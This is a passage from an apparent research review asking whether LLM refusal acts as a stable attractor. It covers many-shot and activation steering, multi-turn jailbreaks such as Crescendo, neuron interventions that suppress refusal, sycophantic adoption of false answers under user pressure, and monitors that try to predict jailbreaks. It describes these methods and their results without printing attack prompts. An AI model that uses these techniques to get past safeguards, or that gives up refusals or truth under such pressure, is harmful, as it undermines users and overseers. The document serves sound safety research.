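This is a close fit for a formula with four constants, but the held-out results came from steering strengths next to those used for fitting, and they covered the same numbers of examples. The correlations therefore don't show whether a curve measured with a few examples can predict what happens with many more. High correlations are also easier to get when many results lie near 0% or 100%, as they did here.

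The formula fails when steering is too strong. The model's answers then approach an even split between "Yes" and "No", even after many examples, probably because steering pushes the activations outside their normal range. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that their steering vectors may not have captured the relevant concept in that model, or that the model may represent it in a more complex way.

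### A steep curve is not a tipping point

Bigelow and colleagues describe the crossover as a boundary between phases, because behaviour can change quickly around it. A simple case of their formula shows why this needn't be a tipping point. Suppose the log-odds of compliance are

−4 + 0.5 N.

Compliance is then 2% with no examples, 12% with 4, 50% with 8, 88% with 12 and 98% with 16. Between 4 and 12 examples, the model goes from usually refusing to usually complying. Each number of examples gives only one compliance rate, so removing eight of the twelve examples brings compliance back from 88% to 12%. In the one-variable model with k = 3, by contrast, the same request can have two stable refusal rates.

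Making the curve steeper doesn't change this. If the log-odds were −40 + 5N, compliance would jump from 0.7% at 7 examples to 99.3% at 9, but removing the examples would still lower it along the same curve. Compliance passes 50% at the crossover number, but the formula is the same on both sides of it.

An average can also hide jumps in individual contexts. If the model switched abruptly in every context, but 12% of contexts had switched by 4 examples, half by 8 and 88% by 12, the average would be the same smooth curve. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, so their close fit doesn't rule out such jumps. Researchers could check for them by adding examples to one context at a time. They could also vary the steering strength in small steps to fill in the curve between whole numbers of examples.

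### Two behaviours at the same number

Two stable behaviours at the same N would be better evidence for a tipping point. *Spin-Based Modeling of Perception as Emergent from contextualized Internal Evaluation* (2025) describes a mathematical model of perception in which several stable states become possible under the same conditions when one parameter passes a threshold. The model also shows hysteresis.

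The experiments with planted examples couldn't have found a critical amount of context, because the researchers wrote all the examples and recorded only the next answer, so the model's own answers never became part of the context. In a real conversation they would, and the same formula could then give a very different result.

Suppose the log-odds of compliance start at −4 + 0.5N after N planted examples, and the user then keeps making similar requests. Each compliant reply adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and each refusal subtracts 0.5. With 8 planted examples, the model is equally likely to comply with or refuse the first request, but either response makes the same behaviour more likely next time. Half of the conversations end in almost constant compliance and half in almost constant refusal.

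| Planted examples | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next reply complies | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Conversation settles into compliance | 0.2% | 7% | 50% | 93% | 99.8% |

So a model can respond smoothly to added examples and still have two lasting behaviours, provided that its own replies count as evidence and keep accumulating. It isn't clear that they do, because Simhi and colleagues found that the last reply mattered far more than older ones, and in Jordan's experiments some models became more willing to comply after refusing. To test this directly, researchers could put the same number of examples in many conversations, let the model write its own replies to similar requests, and check whether the conversations separate into two groups that stay apart.

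### A transition that sharpens

Physicists also recognise a phase transition by how it sharpens as the system grows. The change is gradual in a small system and would be abrupt in an infinite one. A critical number of examples would be a more meaningful idea if the transition sharpened in this way, even without two stable behaviours at the same N.

Some problems in statistics have a critical amount of data. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) discusses finding which few of many variables affect an outcome, given noisy examples. Under certain conditions, there is a critical number of examples. With 10% fewer, even the best possible method can barely tell whether there is any pattern to find, while with 10% more it almost always can. As the number of variables grows, the same becomes true for any fixed margin, such as 1%.

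The difficulty for language models is choosing what should play the part of size. One candidate is the strength of the initial tendency to refuse. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues without steering, the log-odds can be rewritten as

|b| [(N/N*)^(1−α) − 1].

A stronger initial tendency to refuse (a larger |b|) makes the change sharper relative to the crossover number N*. With α = 0 and b = −4, compliance rises from 12% to 88% as N goes from 0.5N* to 1.5N*. With b = −40, the same rise happens between 0.95N* and 1.05N*. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of one model with different amounts of safety training. A positive result would establish a sharp threshold, but not that refusal is an attractor, because the formula still gives only one compliance rate for each N.

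AI researchers often use the term "phase transition" more loosely. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) gave agents simulated puzzles and increased the number of facts they had to track, such as where objects were. In the main puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 facts and always failed with 20 or more. A finer scan put its critical size at about 14 facts, compared with about 19 for GPT-4o mini and about 10 for Llama 3 70B.

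Song and Cai say they are not claiming a phase transition in the strict sense, and they did not measure whether the change sharpens with system size. Their main criterion was a drop of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings. The smooth curve from −4 + 0.5N also changes by more than that, rising 48 points between 8 and 16 examples. Song and Cai also chose this puzzle for the main experiment partly because success on it had dropped sharply in a pilot.

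They argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a smoother decline. But when a task requires many correct steps, a small change in the error rate can greatly change the success rate. An agent that must get 40 steps right succeeds 67% of the time if it gets 1% of steps wrong, but only 13% of the time if it gets 5% wrong.

### When a few words decide

Abrupt changes can also occur within a single reply. Li and colleagues use the term "critical window" for the few steps of generation that settle some feature of the output, such as the answer. To find one, they cut off the end of a finished reply, let the model write a new ending, and check whether the feature stays the same. The answer usually stays the same if they cut only a little, but it may change if they cut back past the critical window.

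Their main theorem concerns two kinds of output, one of which is a subset of the other, such as correct answers within all answers to a question. Suppose a correct reply is cut short so that the remaining text still shows which question it answers, but no longer shows that the answer was going to be correct. The theorem states that replies rewritten from the remaining text will be distributed almost like answers to that question in general. It also sets a limit on the difference between the two distributions, and this limit shrinks as the two conditions are met more exactly.

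To study jailbreaks, Li and colleagues consider a simplified model that can produce either safe or harmful replies. Safe replies begin with some form of refusal and harmful ones don't, so the first few words determine which kind of reply follows. This could explain why Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a reasoning model often commits to refusing or complying after a single sentence.

Such a switch can happen without an attractor. If an opening word is 1,000 times more likely in a safe reply than in a harmful one, it adds 6.9 to the log-odds of a safe reply, which raises the probability of a safe reply from 50% to 99.9%. A whole message could have a similar effect, which may be why most of the fall in the refusal projection during the STAR jailbreaks came at the first turn.

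The experiments on full replies used reasoning and knowledge questions, not refusals. Li and colleagues counted a critical window when keeping slightly more of the original reply raised the chance of getting the same answer by more than 50 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems, this happened in 42% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen2.5 7B. Replies with such windows were less accurate. The same procedure applied to refusals would show how many words of a refusal a model needs to keep before it reliably refuses again.

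## Whether a model recovers when the pressure is withdrawn

If pressure tipped a model out of refusal, the model should keep complying after the pressure stops. The most thorough study of what happens afterwards, *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), measures whether models give up a false answer that a user has talked them into, rather than whether they return to refusing. The same design could test refusal but would run into the same problems.

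### A false answer and its retraction

Shnaidman took 500 multiple-choice questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which covers harder academic material. For each question, a program picked one wrong option at random. The user then argued for that option over three turns, starting with a tentative suggestion and ending with flat insistence, and the model answered each time. Shnaidman then tried to get the model to recover, for example with a message taking the claim back.

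Each model also answered every question in a clean context, with no earlier conversation. Shnaidman read the probability of each option directly from the model, so sampling added no noise, and defined the hysteresis gap as

gap = P(wrong answer after recovery) − P(wrong answer in a clean context).

The subtraction is needed because some wrong answers are tempting without any pressure.

Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were tested on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, giving 14 model-dataset pairs. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU-Pro, the wrong answer's average probability rose from 9.1% in a clean context to 92.5% after the pressure. When the user asked the model to reset and ignore the earlier messages, it fell only to 72.6%, still 63.4 percentage points above the clean context (95% interval 59.8 to 67.2). Across all 14 pairs, the average gap after such a request was 30.3 points, but it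 varied widely. It was close to zero for Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA and slightly negative for Llama 3.1 8B.

Shnaidman counted a pair as restored if the gap was at most 0.025, accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean level, and three other measures were close to their clean values.

| Attempt at recovery | Pressured turns | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | Kept | 2 of 14 |
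| User retracts the claim | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| System prompt says to ignore unsupported claims | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| Model is told to check the facts first | Kept | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary of the conversation | Replaced | 11 of 14 |
| Restatement of the task, excluding user claims | Replaced | 12 of 14 |
| Only the final reset message remains | Removed | 14 of 14 |
| Only the clean question remains | Removed | 14 of 14 |

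These counts make the verbal repairs look less effective than they were. For Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, a reset request lowered the wrong answer's probability from 92.6% to 10.7%, close to the 9.6% in a clean context. This model-benchmark pair still counted as a failure because its accuracy was 3.4 points below the clean level.

The last row of the table had to be 14, because the prompt left after deletion is identical to the clean prompt. The row above it is a slightly better test because it keeps the reset message. Its result shows that the message does no harm by itself.

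Shnaidman also removed the pressured turns one at a time, strongest first, in five pairs with large gaps.

| Pressured turns left | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Three | 0.462 |
| Two | 0.408 |
| One | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

A single tentative suggestion and the model's reply to it were therefore enough to leave more than half of the full gap. Shnaidman describes a clear boundary at the point where the last pressured turn disappears. But with only four settings, the figures fit equally well with a smooth curve on which the first suggestion has the largest effect.

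### What keeps the false answer alive

The length of the conversation doesn't explain the gap, which averaged −0.007 when Shnaidman replaced the pressure with the same number of neutral turns. Merely mentioning the wrong answer explains some of it. The gap was 0.165 after a neutral remark that some people mention that answer, and 0.072 after a statement that it was incorrect. Both are well below the 0.303 from pressure, but the user repeated the wrong answer over three turns of pressure and apparently gave it only once in these controls, so repetition may account for part of the difference.

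The model's own replies are harder to rule out, because they stayed in the context along with the user's messages. Shnaidman acknowledges that the study can't separate the two. In one diagnostic on Qwen2.5 1.5B, Shnaidman applied the pressure and then shuffled the letters attached to the options. On TruthfulQA, the model chose the promoted answer's old letter 22.8% of the time, about chance level, but chose the text of that answer 54.8% of the time. This suggests the model wasn't just copying its earlier single-letter replies, since that would have favoured the old letter. It could still have been staying consistent with what those letters had meant.

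Strong evidence overcame the pressure without anything being deleted from the context. Shnaidman added a passage that was labelled as trusted and built from the benchmark's correct answer. Average accuracy rose from 36.8% after an ordinary reset request to 92.9%, and the share of questions on which the model followed the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. The model was therefore not stuck with the false answer, but it didn't return to its earlier state either. The wrong answer became less likely than in a clean context, which suggests that the passage pushed the model away from that answer more strongly than the user had pushed it toward it.

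### Why a gap is not yet hysteresis

A test for hysteresis requires returning the control parameter to its old value. If that parameter is the pressure in the whole context, a retraction does not do this, because three messages arguing for the wrong answer are still there alongside the one or two that retract them.

A model with only one stable response to each context could produce the same gap. In log-odds, the average probabilities for Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU-Pro went from −2.3 in a clean context to +2.5 after the pressure and +1.0 after the reset request. The pressure added 4.8 and the request removed 1.5. A model that added up the evidence in its context would produce these shifts if it gave the request about a third of the weight of the three assertions combined.

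Deleting the pressured turns removes the pressure, but it also erases the state whose persistence is being tested, so even a model with strong hysteresis would recover. The truncated histories in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* have the same limitation.

Both problems go away if we treat the pressure in the user's newest message as the control parameter and the accumulated text as the state. The pressure can then return to its earlier level while the history stays in place. Shnaidman's neutral-turn control already allows one such comparison. The conversations had the same number of turns and ended with the same kind of request to answer factually, but the average gap was 0.303 after pressure and −0.007 after neutral turns, so the models' answers depended on the earlier turns. The study measured the answer only once, right after the reset request,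 so it doesn't show whether this effect would have lasted. Over further neutral turns, the gap should shrink towards zero if there is one stable state, whereas some conversations should stay at the false answer indefinitely if there are two.

### Evidence closer to refusal

No published experiment appears to have raised and then lowered the pressure on a model while tracking its refusal rate. In the closest study, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four open models 32 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and 32 of it helping with harmless ones, followed by a new harmful request. They changed the order of the examples but kept the mixture the same.

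Three of the models complied most when the harmful examples came last. Putting the harmless examples last lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B, 19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 in OLMo 3.1 32B. The order hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B. Placing the harmful examples in the middle gave nearly the same result as placing them first, so compliance depended on whether any of them were close to the final request.

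This result counts against a strong form of hysteresis, in which early compliance would keep its full effect through 32 harmless exchanges. It doesn't show that refusal recovered completely, which would require a comparison with conversations that never contained the harmful examples. Like the other experiments with planted examples, this one also couldn't reveal a state that a model sustains through its own replies.

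A more natural case suggests that a model may not recover. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* followed three open models through 51 replies each, with another copy of the same model playing a persistent adversarial user. As the conversations went on, a safety classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, but the model's replies kept getting less safe. By the end, 15% to 44% of the replies were safe, depending on the model and the request.

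The lack of recovery after milder input looks like hysteresis, but the pressure may not have fallen at all, because the user never gave up the harmful goal. The researchers caution that a message can look safe and still serve that goal. Once a model has started to give dangerous instructions, for example, a request to explain the next step is not alarming in itself.

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) withdrew the pressure more cleanly, though within a single reply. Liu changed the activity of one neuron to stop a model from refusing, then ended the intervention partway through the reply. Llama 3.1 8B went back to refusing if the intervention ended early, but not once it had lasted about 32 tokens. Once Qwen2.5 3B had stopped refusing, it did not start again after the intervention ended. If refusal were a basin of attraction, a model would recover from a short intervention but not a long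 one, as Llama did.

Liu attributes the persistence to the text already written, and an experiment on output language supports this. After a push switched a model from English to Chinese, the model usually stayed in Chinese when the push was released. When Liu instead supplied a Chinese opening without any push, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. Liu concludes that this is "not bistability", because the neuron doesn't hold a second state. That seems right about the neuron, but in a conversation the text is the state, and a model that keeps writing more of the same because of earlier text shows the kind of persistence an attractor would need. The refusal result rests on one neuron per model, and the Llama replies that got past refusal contained no usable harmful instructions.

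### When the meaning returns but refusal does not

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, tested another kind of reversal. They gave 108 requests, each in three forms, to the open model Qwen3.5-VL-27B. The first form requested text that stated an offensive or otherwise harmful claim. The second requested the claim as a question, which removes the endorsement, and the third requested the question followed by an affirmation, which restores it. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions.

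Xu and colleagues then selected the 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. In all 13, the model's response to the affirmed question endorsed the original claim. They compared the activations at layer 52 of 64 for the two forms that endorse the claim, the statement and the affirmed question. When they copied the statement's activations into the run on the affirmed question, the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. Most of the effect depended on the refusal direction. The part of the difference that matched the original change from statement to question restored refusal in 11 cases. After they removed that part's component along the refusal direction, it restored refusal in only one.

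The 13 cases therefore show that two requests with nearly the same meaning can leave a model in different internal states, and that the difference affects whether it refuses. Copying in the statement's activations is a strong intervention, since the remaining layers then receive much the same input as when the model refused. But the result probably extends beyond these 13 cases. Adding the average difference to 15 new cases of the same kind restored refusal in 11, though it also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless requests.

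Xu and colleagues chose these cases because refusal failed to return, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. The published rates imply that the model went back to refusing at least 10 other requests once the question was affirmed. In a separate set of 105 samples, questioning lowered the refusal projection, and affirmation reversed 63% of that drop.

The results don't show hysteresis either, because each form was a single prompt and the model had no earlier replies to sustain its behaviour. The affirmed question still contains the question, just as a retracted claim stays in the context. We would expect partial recovery if both parts of the text affect the model's response.

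### A test for refusal

A direct test would need requests of equal severity that the model sometimes refuses, and user messages that vary in how strongly they press it to comply, here from 1 (no pressure) to 5. The experimenter would then run pairs of conversations like this one.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, falling branch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
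| Pressure, rising branch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both conversations have eight turns and end at level 3, but one reaches it from a higher level and the other from a lower one. The model writes its own replies throughout. If the conversations differ much in length, neutral text can be added to the shorter one.

To measure refusal, the experimenter makes many copies of each conversation at that point and adds the same probe request to every copy. The refusal rate is the share of copies in which the model refuses. The experimenter then discards the copies, so the probe never becomes part of the conversation. The probe should request something the earlier replies didn't supply, since the model might otherwise comply only because it had already given the answer. Repeating this at every pressure level gives one curve for rising pressure and one for falling pressure. If there is hysteresis,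 the model should refuse less on the falling curve than on the rising curve at the same pressure.

The steps in pressure need to be small. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight newer models and found that in 84% of the cases where a model ended up with the user's answer, it had first adopted that answer right after the first push. If refusal behaves similarly, starting with an ordinary push would miss most of the transition. Models that never comply, even at level 5, can't be tested for hysteresis this way.

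The falling branch also contains more of the user's arguments, which could explain a gap between the branches. To check, the experimenter would replace the model's replies in the falling branch with refusals of similar length and leave the user's messages unchanged. Most of the gap should disappear if the model's own compliance sustains the new state. If the gap stays the same, the user's arguments are responsible.

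A system that responds slowly can trace a loop even with only one stable state, so the speed of the test also matters. In the one-variable model with k = 1.5, lowering h by 0.25 every turn from +1 gives a refusal rate of 70% when h reaches 0, while raising it from −1 at the same pace gives 30%. If the experimenter waits ten turns at each value, the two rates become 51% and 49%. With k = 3, a wide gap remains no matter how long the experimenter waits. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) reports a loop from slow adjustment in an actual agent with an added mood variable. The agent showed no loop when the variable had no memory, and the loop grew as the variable's inertia increased. A test of refusal should therefore run at two or more speeds and check whether the gap remains at the slowest.

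The area between the two curves summarises the gap in one number. *When Regulation Has Memory* (2026), a study of simulated agents, calculates this area for each matched pair of runs, then averages over the pairs. The same approach would suit refusal, because a hundred copies of one conversation share a single history and are weak evidence of how other conversations would go.

Plotting each conversation separately would also help, because an average could hide a split between them. If there are two stable states, some conversations would return to refusal as the pressure is reduced while the rest kept complying, even after more turns at the same level of pressure.

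## Whether anything warns before refusal gives way

If refusal recovers more slowly as a conversation approaches failure, a pattern called critical slowing down, this could warn developers that a model is close to complying. No published study appears to have measured this. The available evidence comes from theory, other fields, and alarms that predict failures in other ways.

### How slow recovery shows in a record

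An experimenter can disturb a system and time its return. Someone who has only a record of the system must rely on the disturbances that chance supplies. Let x be the distance of some quantity, such as the refusal projection, from its resting value. Near a stable state,

next x = a x + e,

where a is the share of a disturbance that survives to the next turn and e is a new random disturbance.

The two standard warning signs follow from this rule. Multiplying both sides by x and averaging eliminates e, because new disturbances are unrelated to old ones. The correlation between successive measurements then equals a, as *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives. For the variance, suppose e has variance s² and the variance of x has settled at V. Then V = a²V + s², so

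V = s² / (1 − a²).

As a approaches 1, the correlation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit, because old disturbances are still present when new ones arrive. In the one-variable model with k = 3, a rises from 0.39 to 0.87 near the tipping point, so the variance increases by a factor of about 3.5.

Conversations offer few measurements. If the true value of *a* is 0.39, an estimate from 20 turns has a standard error of about 0.2, so one conversation could hardly distinguish 0.4 from 0.7. Climate researchers have the same difficulty even with longer records. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, detecting rising correlation took about 75 years of data under conditions where 50 years were just enough to detect rising variance.

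### When the signs fail

Slowing down occurs when conditions change gradually and a stable state weakens until it disappears. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways for a system to tip. Chance fluctuations can push it out of a stable state that has not weakened, or conditions can change so fast that the system never settles and its recovery can't be measured. The standard warning signs are unreliable in both cases.

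Refusal could give way with or without warning. If a model responds only to its last reply, a long run of refusals can end by chance. In the STAR jailbreaks, nearly all of the drop in the refusal projection came at the first turn, so there were no earlier turns in which to notice a warning.

Chance escapes can also produce false warnings. To leave a basin by chance, a system usually needs an unusual run of disturbances in one direction, which has high variance and correlation. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, point out that someone who studies only records ending in a transition may therefore find warning signs even though the basin never changed. The same pattern appears in large excursions after which the system returns to its old state. An analysis of only successful jailbreaks would have the same selection problem.

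The warning signs can even reverse. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) studied basins that become narrower and steeper without becoming shallower. The steeper sides return small disturbances faster, so variance and correlation fall. But the edge is also closer, so escape becomes more likely. Halving the basin's width makes the system escape four times sooner. In their simulation of 5,000 populations of a species losing territory, variance and correlation dropped by more than half, and every population collapsed. By the same reasoning, if a model's refusals became more uniform during a conversation, they might be getting more secure or closer to failing.

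Real slowing can also stay hidden if researchers measure the wrong quantity. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyses a system that loses stability in one direction while the measurement mixes that direction with unrelated, stable fluctuations. The variances add, so the slowing is visible only when the unstable direction contributes a large enough share of the total variance.

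If the unrelated fluctuations had no memory and a variance of 10, in units of s², the total variance in the example above would rise by only 26%, and the correlation would rise from 0.04 to 0.25 instead of from 0.39 to 0.87. The refusal projection could have this problem, because nobody knows whether refusal would lose stability along the refusal direction. Zhong and Li's persona push was far from parallel to that direction, which suggests that refusal might not.

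### Seizures and arguments

Epileptic seizures were once a prominent example of slowing down before a sudden change. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz tested the idea in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019), using 2,056 hours of recordings from about 1,650 brain sites in 28 patients, covering 105 seizures. They computed the variance and correlation of the signal in windows of about 20 seconds, then compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording.

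They also shuffled the intervals between seizures to create 19 sets of false seizure times for each patient. A site counted only if the real times gave a larger difference than all 19 false sets. About one site in seven passed, and most of those showed signs of faster recovery. After further checks, signs of slowing remained in only two or three patients, at 1% to 2% of their recorded sites.

Both measures also rose and fell with daily rhythms such as sleep, so an apparent warning could reflect only the time of day. In a conversation, an apparent warning could similarly reflect only the number of turns or a change of topic.

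A study of human arguments is closer to refusal. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) models how two people stop repairing misunderstandings. Its model is mathematically the same as the one-variable model of refusal, with the tendency to repair in place of the tendency to refuse.

Litchiowong looked for slowing down in 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, of which 389 ended in a personal attack. The main measure, available for 500 of the discussions, was how much the two editors differed in the emotion with which they used the same words, as judged by a classifier. Litchiowong computed the variance of this measure over five-turn windows and tested whether it was rising or falling over the last five turns.

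The trend clearly differed between discussions that broke down and those that stayed civil (p = 0.001). One turn earlier, the difference was weaker (p = 0.028) and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Two turns earlier, there was no reliable difference.

The variance fell in both groups, and fell more before an attack, whereas slowing down predicts a rise. Litchiowong suggests that the variance peaks earlier and then falls as the discussion settles into its new state. But if so, variance should rise in earlier windows, and these showed no reliable difference between the groups.

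A simpler measure, how much vocabulary the speakers shared, fits the theory better. The correlation between its successive values tended to rise before attacks and fall in civil discussions (p < 0.001). This is the study's most favourable result, although the measure's variance fell.

The emotional measure could not have served as a live warning, because it was calculated from the whole discussion, including later turns. It also did not reliably distinguish the two groups in 1,169 Reddit discussions. Litchiowong acknowledges that the Wikipedia result may not generalise.

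### Alarms that come too late

A monitor can distinguish failures from successes almost perfectly without ever giving advance warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues showed this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They marked the token where each loop began and set every monitor to raise an alarm on about 5% of healthy replies.

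One deliberately trivial rule raised an alarm only when a reply reached the length limit. It separated looping replies from healthy ones almost perfectly, but its median alarm came about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began. Probes on the model's activations did better. The table gives the results for the simplest probe.

| Model | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
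|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

Across all the probes, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral, it always came after the loop had started, and the probes detected no clear sign of the loop beforehand.

Even the early alarms may partly have tracked reply length, because loops usually began after the point where healthy replies had ended. On prompts from new sources, the share of early alarms from Llama's simple probe fell to 20%. The method would still suit refusal if the first compliant reply replaced the start of the loop as the event to predict.

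In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) evaluated alarms for multi-turn jailbreaks in much the same way. They fed conversations to Qwen2.5 7B and projected its activations onto five directions related to refusal. A small network used these projections and other information from the activations to give each turn a risk score. The system raised an alarm when the running total of the scores passed a threshold. When the total was close to the threshold, the system also simulated how the conversation might continue with a hostile or a harmless user.

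On three test sets, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first reply that at least two of three classifiers labeled harmful. It also went off in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five ordinary safety classifiers, which classified each turn separately, raised their alarms on average 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the harmful reply.

The activations therefore contain useful information roughly one turn in advance. But Yan and colleagues trained the system to distinguish attacks from harmless conversations on the same topics, so it may detect how attackers talk, whether or not the model's refusal is weakening. Comparing successful and failed attacks would be more informative, because both contain an attacker.

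### Predicting which attacks succeed

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) made that comparison in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks of up to eight turns against four open models, and 69.6% succeeded. They used a text encoder to turn each message into a vector, so that each conversation traced a path through the vector space. They measured the path's shape, including its length, how direct it was and how long it continued in one direction.

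A classifier using these measurements had an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Nearly all of this performance came from the number of turns, because failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average.

To remove this clue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long. This left 2,926 conversations, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, scored 0.57 on all six turns and no better than chance on the first four.

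The opening turns therefore contain some information about the outcome, but not much. When the six-turn classifier predicted success, it was right about 30% of the time, compared with a success rate of 21.9% in this set. The published rates also imply that the set contains only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful attacks. The rest succeeded too quickly to be included, so they left the least time for a warning.

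These predictions can work even if refusal doesn't recover more slowly from disturbances before it fails. Models comply with some kinds of request more readily than others, and the opening turns may reveal which kind the attacker is making. Refusal also failed at different rates across the four models, from 48% for GPT-OSS-120B to 81% for Qwen2.5 7B, so a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising a model from its style. In the one-variable model with k = 0, a disturbance never lasts to the next turn, but anyone who knows h can still predict the refusal rate.

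Refusal can be predicted even without a conversation. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the probes made confident predictions about whether the model would refuse in about 83% of cases, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. A single prompt has no earlier turns to recover from, so these probes must be detecting something other than slow recovery.

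### Variance that rises by itself

Researchers who record only whether a model refused face a statistical trap. Score a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0, and let p be the refusal rate. The variance is then

p (1 − p).

The variance of a refuse-or-comply outcome is 0.0475 at a refusal rate of 95%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.25 at 50%. It therefore rises about fivefold as refusal falls from 95% to 50%, even if the replies are independent. This increase alone is not evidence of critical slowing down, because the lower refusal rate is enough to produce it.

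Entropy, another measure of how mixed the outcomes are, has the same property. For a yes-or-no outcome, it rises from 0.29 bits at a 95% refusal rate to 1 bit at 50%. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took requests that GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 had refused, reworded each 25 times, and computed the entropy of the resulting refusals, partial answers and full answers, a measure the paper calls Refusal Boundary Entropy. GPT-4o refused 95.63% of the rewordings and GPT-4.1 refused 94.72%.

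The measure helps find requests close to the boundary. Most requests had an entropy of zero, but 27.7% of those given to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those given to GPT-4.1 had at least one rewording that got some help. But if the entropy rose during a conversation, the rise could come entirely from a falling refusal rate.

A model's response to a nudge has a similar problem, because its size depends on the starting refusal rate. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds of refusing lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 92%, but from 50% to 38%. The second drop is four times as large, but it doesn't necessarily last longer. A test for slowing down must therefore measure what share of the initial effect remains on later turns.

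Correlation between successive outcomes avoids this problem because its formula divides by the variance. For the two-state chain that Simhi and colleagues fitted, this correlation equals the memory factor, which they used to estimate how quickly the starting state stops affecting the chain. Most combinations of model and dataset took about ten turns to come within 0.01 of their long-run behaviour. This is the nearest thing to a published recovery time for refusal. But each estimate describes a whole set of conversations, so it can't show whether recovery slowed before a model stopped refusing, and similarity between neighbouring questions inflates the estimate.

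Correlation between successive values can also rise for reasons unrelated to recovery. If the refusal projection falls steadily, successive values resemble each other because of the trend. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* points out that frequent measurement has the same effect. This may partly explain the values of 0.958 to 0.993 in *Human Values Matter* (2026), which used correlation in population size, not refusal, to judge how close simulated societies of language-model agents were to collapse.

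Averaging over overlapping windows creates correlation too. Neighbouring five-turn windows share four turns, so their averages have a correlation of 0.8 even when the turns are independent. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) reports that running totals in 202 conversations had an average correlation of about 0.91 from one turn to the next. SafeDream's running total would also be strongly correlated by construction.

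Schessl also examined 65 associations between measurements and labels that looked significant when the analysis treated every turn as independent. Of these, 46.2% were no longer significant under a stricter test that resampled whole conversations. One person supplied most of the data, so the percentage may differ elsewhere, but a study of refusal would also need to resample whole conversations.

### Measuring recovery directly

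A direct test avoids most of these problems, because the experimenter knows when each disturbance happened. The experimenter would copy the conversation many times at every turn and disturb half of the copies by subtracting a little of the refusal direction during one reply. All the copies would then continue for several turns under the same pressure, with the model writing its own replies. The experimenter would discard the copies afterwards, as in the test for hysteresis.

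Before each later reply, the experimenter would record the difference in average refusal projection between the nudged copies and the untouched ones. The table shows the pattern to expect if the one-variable model's recovery factors applied.

| Turns after the nudge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, far from the tipping point | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Difference, close to the tipping point | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

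The nudge should reach later turns only through the words that the model wrote. Software often stores the results of earlier computation to save time, so the experimenter would have to delete these results and recompute them from the text. Otherwise the altered activations could directly influence later replies. A nudge that changes no words would not affect later turns, and a very strong one could push many copies out of refusal permanently, so a pilot would have to find a strength in between.

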